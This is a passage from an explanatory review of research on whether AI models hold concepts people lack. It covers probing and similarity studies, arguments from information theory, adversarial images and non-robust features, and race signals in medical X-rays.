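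The interpretation condition is the least reliable. Interpretation can fail because the labelling method is poor or because a correct description has too many parts, and neither means that people lack a concept. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a structure with a clear effect may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

Showing that part of a model represents a human concept is easier than showing that it represents none. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a two-part test from a definition by Freiesleben. Under this test, part of a model represents a human concept if it becomes active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the output. Researchers can run the test for any concept they think of, but to show that a part matches no human concept, they would have to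 run it for every human concept, including every combination of concepts that people could describe.

The examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical, as Pierucci and colleagues state, and some would not be missing concepts even if they were found. One feature makes distant words more likely to share some detail of spelling. People could describe it completely, so it would only be an unexpected factor. Another feature tracks a joint relation between clause depth, word position, punctuation and text length. No grammatical category matches this relation, but all four parts have names, and the difficulty would be in combining them.

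A better candidate is an imagined feature that responds to all of the following:

- a deceptive promise in a dialogue
- a deceptive cadence in a piece of music
- an exception that changes how a legal rule reads
- a late branch that changes the result of a computer program
- a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background

"A broken expectation" roughly describes these five cases. If the feature consistently did not respond to other broken expectations, and nobody could find what set the five apart, that would be some evidence that people lack the concept. Ordinary words would still give a fair first approximation.

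Pierucci and colleagues argue that research keeps finding familiar concepts because researchers mostly look for concepts they already have. In many studies, researchers choose a concept and then train a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from a network's activations. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers commonly judge it by whether people can name what it finds. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so much room for alien life has shown no sign of any. The comparison is a good reason not to treat the lack of real examples of concepts beyond people as proof that no such concepts exist, but it doesn't show that they do. Pierucci and colleagues also expect human categories to be prominent in models that learn mostly from human writing.

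### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a network's internal states have more properties than people have descriptions. The state of a network at one moment in a calculation is the list of its activations. A property, such as "the activation of unit 17 is above 0.5", divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. Any set of states counts as a property here, whether or not the network uses it.

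A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or computer code. In principle, people could list all descriptions from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members can be numbered this way.

If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, a numbered list of descriptions cannot cover every property. To prove this, we can choose an endless series of different states and number them as well. We then define a new property that state 1 has exactly when it lacks the property that description 1 picks out, state 2 has exactly when it lacks the property that description 2 picks out, and so on. The new property differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. This definition is not on the list either, because it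 refers to the meanings of all the descriptions at once, and including it would lead to a contradiction. The mathematician Georg Cantor introduced this style of proof in 1891.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't apply to the properties a trained model uses. Real activations have a limited number of digits, and real networks run on finite code. A trained model's weights and code therefore describe any property it computes, and Pierucci and colleagues accept code as a form of description. No program can compute a property that has no description, so no model can use one. Human understanding depends on whether a property also has a short description that means something to people.

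Pierucci and colleagues recognise that in a real network the gap becomes a matter of length. Ten units that can each be on or off are enough to show it. They have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and since a property can include or leave out each state, there are

2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10³⁰⁸ properties.

With 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), the number of texts 100 characters long is

30¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁸.

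Even if every text described a different property, including the texts that are gibberish, together they would cover fewer than one property in 10¹⁶⁰.

Slightly longer texts close this gap, since there are enough texts of 209 characters, about three lines of print, to give each of the 10³⁰⁸ properties its own. But nearly all of these texts would be arbitrary codes that a reader would have to look up in a table. The required length also doubles with each unit added to the network, so a network of twenty units would need texts of about 214,000 characters, the length of a short book.

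The number of properties doesn't depend on what a network has learned. It is the same before training, when the weights are random, as after, and the same whether the network is trained on human writing or on noise. Ten light switches also have 1,024 states and 10³⁰⁸ properties, so a number this large doesn't show that a system contains concepts beyond human understanding.

A network may be able to use only a tiny fraction of the possible properties. Suppose that the ten units feed into a single unit that switches on when a weighted sum passes a threshold, which is how the spam filter classifies messages. A standard result in geometry shows that, across all possible weights, such a unit can pick out fewer than 10²⁴ of the 10³⁰⁸ properties. There are far more 100-character texts than that, so in this case each usable property could have its own short text.

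A network with enough hidden units between the ten and the output could compute any of the 10³⁰⁸ properties. Training would favour the ones that reduce its errors, and these depend on the data. A network learning to predict human writing would benefit from the concept "question" but not from an arbitrary list of 512 states. It might also form useful distinctions that nobody has named, but we cannot tell how many by counting the possible properties. Pierucci and colleagues agree that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question.

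### Short explanations and their errors

In algorithmic information theory, the Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that computes it. "More than five of the ten units are on" has a short program, but most properties of ten units have no program much shorter than a 1,024-bit table with one bit for each state.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to explanations, which it defines as stand-in models simple enough for people to interpret. Rao proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must give a different output for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model's function, so the model could not be the more complex of the two.

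A model's complexity in this sense is the length of the shortest program that computes the same thing, so no simpler stand-in can always be right. That length can be much smaller than the number of weights suggests. A ten-line program might perfectly reproduce what a network with a billion weights computes, and researchers usually can't rule this out because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

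A description that gets one output wrong may also be good enough. Suppose that ten units set off an alarm whenever more than five of them are on, except in one arbitrary state. Leaving out the exception makes the rule simpler, and wrong for only one of the 1,024 states. Most properties cannot be approximated by such a short text. Even if a text may be wrong about up to a tenth of the states, it covers at most about 10¹⁴⁵ properties. All the 100-character texts together then cover at most about 10²⁹³ of the 10³⁰⁸ properties, or one in 10¹⁵. A trained model could resemble either the alarm or a typical property from the full list, and Rao's theorem holds in both cases.

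A model with many inputs can still have a short explanation. Rao describes how to explain any model whose output changes smoothly, by dividing the range of inputs into small cells and recording one output for each. With ten steps per input, two inputs give 100 cells, and the 64 pixels of Burrell's digit images give 10⁶⁴. Rao cites this growth as one reason models with many inputs are so hard to explain. But the number of cells is only an upper limit on the length required. The spam filter's total, for example, depends on 1,899 inputs, and 1,900 numbers describe it exactly.

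Rao also argues that an explanation can be simpler if it only has to hold near a particular case. The lender's statement that a debt of 0.4 would have been enough is one such explanation.

A short description of a program may not help people understand it. A program that learns a board game only by playing against itself needs no outside data. If the computation is repeatable, the rules of the game, the training code and the random-number generator's starting number determine all the program's final weights. The rules, code and starting number make a fairly short text, so the trained program is not very complex by Kolmogorov's measure, even if it has millions of weights. Yet nobody could tell from reading that text why the program made a particular move.

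Meaningful descriptions are often short only because of what the listener already knows. The word "dog" has three letters, but a program that recognises dogs has to spell out what they look like. Rao cites a theorem that changing the computer on which programs run alters the complexity of any function by no more than a fixed amount, and treats that amount as negligible when the function is complex enough. But the amount may be enormous for explanations to people, because the difference between a bare computer and an educated adult includes every concept the adult has learned. Ptolemy would have needed a long course in physics to understand the word "electron". Similarly, a machine concept that would take a whole book to describe today might take one sentence for people who had learned the right ideas first.

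## Measured differences between human and machine concepts

Researchers can look for machine concepts that people lack by comparing how people and models group the same objects.

### Odd-one-out choices

A common test presents three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and asks which is the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) treats the choice as picking the most similar pair. Researchers can instead ask separately how similar the objects in each pair are, as Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) did with models that handle both images and text. But people asked to give ratings may use the scale differently. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) notes that odd-one-out choices avoid this problem, and that people can make them without knowing how similar they find two things.

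Many of these studies use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. There are about 1.06 billion ways to pick three of them, so researchers collect a sample of choices and fit a formula that predicts the rest. The formula gives each object a weight on each of a few dozen dimensions, and no weight can be negative. Multiplying two objects' weights on each dimension and adding up the products gives their similarity. Here is a made-up example with three dimensions:

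| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Flamingo | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The similarity is 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 for suit and car, 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 for car and flamingo, and 0 for suit and flamingo. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to *e* raised to its similarity, which is 4.48, 1.49 and 1.00 for the three pairs. The formula predicts that people will pair the suit with the car, and so reject the flamingo, 4.48 / 6.97 = 64% of the time.

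Fitting adjusts the weights until the predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible, while keeping most weights at or near zero. The resulting dimensions have no names, so people look at the objects with the largest weights on each dimension and describe what those objects have in common. If clothes, tools and vehicles had the largest weights on dimension 1, someone might name it "made by people".

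### Appearance and meaning in an image network

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this method to VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each set of three images, they simulated the network's choice by finding the two images whose activations just before the output layer were most alike. Twenty million simulated choices produced 70 dimensions, and 4.7 million human choices produced 68.

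Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, then judged whether each was mainly about meaning, such as food, or about appearance, such as roundness. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's were mostly about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

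This is a difference in emphasis, and people have words for most of what the network emphasises, such as "green" or "stringy". The experts could not tell what kind of property was reflected by six of the network's 70 dimensions and five of the 68 human ones. However, on the separate question of whether each dimension reflected a single concept, the network's dimensions were less interpretable.

Some of the names given to the network's dimensions were also less accurate than they seemed. One dimension looked like "animal", but it was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some images of animals. Heat maps and computer-generated images had supported the names, and the mismatch appeared only when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions with human ones image by image. One could call this dimension either an unnamed category or a faulty version of "animal", as with the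 network that groups dogs with a few foxes on lawns. Either way, the explanation "the network grouped these pictures because they show animals" would be plausible but sometimes unfaithful. The network also often made the same choice as people while relying on different dimensions, so matching choices are weak evidence of matching concepts.

### What language models answer when asked

Researchers can give language models the test directly. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which was given photographs. Both models are now several generations old. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 derived from human choices.

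| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Dimensions per object needed to predict choices almost as well as all 66 | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Many of the models' dimensions had no close human counterpart but were still understandable. They included vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats, which are narrower than the human dimensions but familiar. Dimensions found only in people included "red", "black" and "tubular". This bias toward categories over visual properties is roughly the reverse of VGG-16's, so machines don't all differ from people in the same way. The models' choices also depended on fewer dimensions per object than human choices did, so they didn't involve too many for a person to follow.

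However, a model's answers may be more humanlike than its internal calculations. Du and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL, an open model whose activations they could read. Similarities based on its answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but those based on its activations correlated at only 0.42. The activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so later stages may explain some of the gap. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the correlations were 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations.

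### Categories inside language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, instead of asking models questions. It compared more than 40 language models with classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. It used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the embeddings into as many groups as people had categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million adjustable numbers, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

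Agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but for most models, human ratings of typicality had a correlation below 0.2 with how close an item's embedding was to that of its category. A model and a person can thus share the category "bird" but organise it differently. However, this comparison uses only one measure of closeness, which might miss how a model represents typicality.

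Shani and colleagues also scored how well each set of categories trades compression against meaning. The score adds two costs. One is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, it is

log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit,

and for four groups of two it is 2 bits. The other cost is distortion, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Smaller groups are usually tighter, so they reduce distortion but take more bits.

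The models' groups scored lower than human categories, and lower is better on this measure. Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend towards statistical compression, while people keep categories that look inefficient but support flexible reasoning. Part of the gap may come from the way they measured it. K-means groups embeddings so that the squared distances within each group are small, so its groups should do well on a score that includes those distances. People did not form categories such as "furniture" to minimise those distances. The models' scores also had no clear relationship to their results on a general knowledge test.

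### Human chess concepts in a network's layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger claim about alien concepts. They studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They trained probes on activations from four of the network's 18 layers (2, 5, 10 and 15) to detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares from which a knight is hard to dislodge).

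In the early layers, the best type of probe was right about 80 to 85% of the time for the clearer concepts. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50 to 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

A failed probe shows only that the probe could not read the concept in that form at that point in the network. The most accurate probes used a weighted sum of activations at a single place in the input sequence, so they would miss a concept that the network had moved elsewhere or stored in a more complicated form. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a small neural network that read all 79 places at once, but it scored only 57 to 67% on standard chess, compared with 77 to 86% for the best probes. It evidently missed information that was there, perhaps because it had to learn from about 81,000 numbers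 per position and at most 1,500 labelled positions.

The chess network may also have no further use for the concept by layer 15, where it is close to choosing a move. What remains could be as ordinary as "this move wins a pawn". High probe accuracy in the early layers is not strong evidence of human-like thinking either, because those layers are close to the description of the board, from which anyone could work out who controls the centre. Lomasov and colleagues did not change any activations to test whether the network uses what the probes detected.

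The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for the best type of probe. The paper describes the overall drop as 10 to 20%, but its results for six concepts and three types of probe show an average drop of about 7.6 percentage points and a maximum of 11.7. The probes were trained only on standard chess, so some of the drop may occur because they don't transfer well to Chess960. The network also plays Chess960 much worse, so it may represent the concepts poorly there, but that wouldn't show that it uses concepts alien to humans.

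Lomasov and colleagues did not identify what, if anything, had replaced the human concepts by layer 15. People may be able to learn even unfamiliar concepts, as grandmasters learned some from the chess program AlphaZero.

### Whether better models converge

If all good models end up with the same concepts, and people have them too, missing concepts should become rarer as models improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued for the first of these conditions in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's view that the things people see are shadows of an ideal reality.

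Among 78 vision models, Huh and colleagues found that those that could solve more tasks represented images in more similar ways. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures. For each picture, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in the vision model matched the nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. Better language models tended to have more matches. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. They also note that this similarity is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

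Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Some measures give even unrelated layers a positive similarity score, which rises with the width of the layers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deep models more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling usually produced.

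Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart things are, which they say refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. For example, two models might both place a photo of a spaniel next to other dogs, while one places dogs as a whole closer to horses and the other places them closer to sofas. Shared neighbours are some reason to expect shared categories, but little reason to expect the same overall organisation.

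Philosophers have also questioned the inference from similarities between models to a single reality behind them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align, but argues that their representations cannot converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking chance correlations for genuine representation.

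### Concepts that any mind might find

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of mind in the same environment will arrive at certain concepts because the world favours them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one mind's concept is guaranteed to be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden quantities.

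Alice's quantity is "natural" if she can work it out from either part alone and if, once she knows it, learning about one part gives her no more information about the other. The temperature of a gas is an example. Two distant chunks of a gas that has settled down have the same temperature, so she can measure it in either one, and the chunks share no other information. The position of one molecule is not natural, because she can work it out only from the chunk that contains the molecule.

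Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's quantity is natural, anyone who knows Bob's can calculate hers. Bob's quantity must account for everything the two parts have in common, and that includes Alice's, which can be read from either part. The guarantee fails for any other kind of quantity, because Bob could use a full description of one part as his quantity. If Alice's cannot be worked out from that part alone, it cannot be calculated from Bob's. Both results hold approximately when the conditions do.

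When this is applied to understanding machines, the model takes Alice's place and people take Bob's. People are then guaranteed to have the ingredients of a machine concept only if the concept is natural, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural quantity does not always exist. The theorem also assumes that both sides make the same predictions. A model that predicts better than people violates this assumption, and such models are often the ones people most want to understand. Even where the guarantee holds, the calculation from human concepts to the machine's could be too long for anyone to follow.

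### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks might learn the same distinction because they share training data or a similar design, and that people might still have no name for it. Whether humans share the models' common concepts has to be tested separately.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) described each of 162 vision models with 50 dimensions and scored every dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. Online participants judged whether the top 64 images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. Participants chose "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions correctly predicted 42% of human odd-one-out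 choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

For pictures of objects, the dimensions that models share tend to be ones people recognise. But the dimensions specific to one model, which people could not interpret, accounted for just as much of how that model arranges images. This may be the best evidence in these comparisons for machine concepts without names, but it is indirect, because a person who sees no pattern in 64 pictures may be looking at several familiar patterns mixed together. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate features that overlap in the same activations. Tools such as sparse autoencoders might find parts that people can name.

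The choice of test material also favours agreement. Every object in THINGS, such as a zucchini or an aardvark, has an ordinary English name, and most of the models were built for tasks that people find useful. An experiment using these objects is unlikely to find a concept in a domain where people have no names for anything.

A more specific reason to expect language models to share human concepts is that tracking the distinctions people write about helps them predict the next word. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations learned from text alone can predict human judgements and align closely with patterns of brain activity.

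Human language can steer a model towards human concepts only as far as writing conveys them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words. Models without experience of the world matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on features that depend on them. A network that learns from telescope images or protein measurements has even less human language to guide it.

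## Experiments on signals that models use and people do not notice

Comparing how people and models group everyday objects will miss any signal that people don't notice. Researchers can find such signals by removing or reversing every cue a person would use, then checking whether a network still gets the answer right.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known case, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon, although people saw no change. Researchers often treated such errors as flukes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the noise contains patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures. They tested this in five steps:

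1. Train a network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.
2. For each training photograph, pick a class at random, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the picture as a cat.
4. Label the altered picture "cat", although to a person it still shows a dog.
5. Train a new network on the altered pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs.

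On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures scored 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the new network scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a normally trained network.

In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learned from ears and tails would then label ordinary dogs as cats. The new networks still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet, so they must have learned to recognize the right class from something other than visible shapes.

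Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes coded as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the class multiplied by the feature is positive on average. It is also robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every picture in the most damaging way allowed. Suppose the average is 0.5 for furriness and an attacker can lower it by only 0.2, to 0.3. Furriness is then robust. If the average is 0.4 for a faint texture and the attacker can lower it by 1.0, to −0.6, the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training would use both features, since nobody attacks the training pictures.

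The new network did learn from the old one, which had seen the correct labels and had shaped the noise, but the old network's knowledge could reach it only through changes that people can hardly see. Some visible features of the new class might also have leaked into the altered pictures. A follow-up that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that this leak could produce a little accuracy when the labels were random. When the labels instead followed the fixed rule, visible features counted against the right answer.

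The experiment doesn't explain all adversarial images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that exploit non-robust features from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights.

Non-robust features are harder than robust ones for people who want to explain a network, because an explanation that mentions only ears and tails would leave out part of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on these features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This conclusion assumes that people can't come to understand the features, and the experiment didn't test whether they can.

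### Real patterns and artefacts

A pattern can predict what a photograph shows without being a property of the thing in the photograph. Lens flare, for example, is systematic, but it comes from the camera as well as the scene. Scientists call such a pattern an artefact.

Artefacts can be useful. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably marks the jump's location but misrepresents its height. A network also transforms its input many times, so some of its predictive patterns may be by-products of the processing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which many internal features share the same units. If that is right, adversarial examples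 result at least partly from how networks store information.

The patterns may also be real but invisible to people. Animals with four kinds of colour receptor can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss, though the contrasts are really in the feathers. To explain a network that used such a pattern, researchers would have to describe something about the pictures, whereas for one that used an artefact they would have to describe how the network processes them.

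One way to tell a real pattern in the data from an artefact of the network is to check whether networks of different designs find it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on relabelled pictures made with a single network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also most easily fooled by adversarial images made for that network. The patterns therefore aren't peculiar to one design, although networks trained in similar ways could share artefacts.

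### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people find adversarial images as baffling as researchers had assumed. They told participants that a machine had labelled some odd pictures and asked them to guess the labels. In one experiment, participants saw patterns such as a golden blob that a network had labelled "bagel", and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time. Across eight experiments, most participants did better than chance.

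Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found much weaker agreement between people and the network. Counting the people who beat chance can mislead when chance is very low. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
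|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Odd patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

Further experiments used harder alternatives. For example, when a network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", participants chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain such a curve. Over ten images, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. With random alternatives, people had apparently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the network was more than 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 of its labels.

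Neither group of experiments tested the kind of noise that makes a model label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in such a picture, but suggested that the reason might be eyesight rather than how people classify objects. Some of the changes are too small to alter any pixel shown on a monitor. Being unable to see a difference of one brightness level doesn't mean that a person lacks a concept.

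People do respond slightly to some noise of this kind. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants saw two versions of the same photograph, altered using neural networks, one towards "cat", say, and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked which version looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette, and could take as long as they liked. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, they chose the version altered towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the images chose that version on 85.3% of trials.

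The effect on people was small but reliable, and it grew with larger changes. It also depended on the question, since participants chose differently from the same pair of pictures when they had to find the truck. So people are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns as networks, even though they look like meaningless noise.

### Networks trained to ignore faint noise

If invisible patterns were the only difference between how networks and people classify pictures, a network trained to ignore those patterns should classify pictures much as people do. Developers can train such a network by including adversarial images, with their correct labels, in its training data. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives some informal support for this prediction. Changes of up to 8 brightness levels that fooled one resistant system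 often seemed to change what people saw too.

A larger test showed that a considerable gap remains. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four networks with this training and generated 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the networks classified differently. One network might label a picture a lion, for instance, and another a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

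Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3%) on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The two networks compared on each picture always gave opposite answers. Every human choice therefore agreed with one of them, and the overall average had to be about 50%. One network could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

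The results for 17 other networks, which played no part in making the pictures, are easier to interpret. On average, these networks agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted noise better did not agree with people noticeably more often.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed pictures so heavily that people might no longer recognise them, while a network still classified them correctly. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the accuracy of a separate program used in place of human viewers fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people gave results in the same direction, but it was too small to show much about how well people recognise such pictures.

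These tests show that the word "lion" can be an inaccurate description of what a network groups together. They don't show that people lack the networks' categories, since everyone tested knew what a lion was. Nobody has described the non-robust features well enough to say whether they are concepts that people lack. Researchers can print the noise pixel by pixel, but the resulting picture contains thousands of small changes, so the difficulty could equally be that it has too many parts for people to follow.

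### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a medical scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They scored the networks by AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a given racial group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

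The networks did very well on chest X-rays, including those from hospitals whose images they had not trained on. They also worked on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. Gichoya and colleagues then checked whether familiar differences between patients could explain the result. The table shows scores for identifying Black patients.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
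| Chest X-ray without bone density information | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these factors comes close to explaining the networks' success, even together. But disease may explain more of it than the other results suggest, because when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75.

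They also degraded the images to find out where the signal was. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80. A network given only one ninth of the image usually did almost as well as one given all of it. Even a grid of 4 by 4 pixels was enough to do better than guessing. In another test, they removed broad areas of light and dark and kept only fine detail. The networks still performed well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

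A signal that survives both when fine detail is removed and when only fine detail remains can't be a single mark in one place. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any image feature responsible for the predictions. Their evidence about people is weaker than their evidence about networks, because they base the claim that experts can't see race in a scan on what radiologists believe, not on a formal test.

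### Tracing the signal to how the images were taken

Later researchers looked for sources of the signal other than the body. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) considered whether the signal might be in how often each shade of grey appears, regardless of where. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) attributed race prediction partly to confounders, other factors that happen to vary with race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced part of it to the technical conditions under which hospitals take the images. Correcting for these conditions also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a diagnostic model to miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

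Gichoya and colleagues had anticipated this sort of explanation. Their networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, and in two of their datasets every patient went through the same process in the same place. But staff can use different settings or positions for different patients on the same machine, so these checks don't rule out the possibility that how the images were taken affected the results.

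Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, searched for differences between groups of scans without starting from a person's guess. Their software describes 20 images from each group and proposes differences in words. It then scores each proposal by how much better it fits one full group than the other, and repeats the process using the best proposals and close-ups of the relevant areas. When the software compared racial groups, the differences it reported were in how the images were taken, not in anatomy.

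This result is tentative because, on 57 pairs of groups with known differences, the software's top answer was right only 47% of the time. Even if two groups of images do differ in the way the software describes, a network may not use that difference. To find out, researchers would have to change the settings while keeping the patient the same and see whether the prediction changed.

Researchers have traced part of the signal to hospitals taking some patients' X-rays under different conditions. This is easy to understand, but radiologists looking for race in bones and lungs would not have thought of it. The rest of the signal is unexplained and may be a mixture of many small differences in bodies, illnesses and hospital routines. Race is a social category, so there is little reason to expect a single unnamed property of the body to explain the rest.

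These networks were trained to predict race, and a network trained to find pneumonia might not use the same signal. However, MIT News (2024) reported that the diagnostic models best at predicting demographic groups also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups, which suggests that they may be using demographic signals as shortcuts. If so, a doctor could take "signs of pneumonia" as the reason for a diagnosis when part of the reason was the patient's demographic group.

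### Sex in retinal photographs

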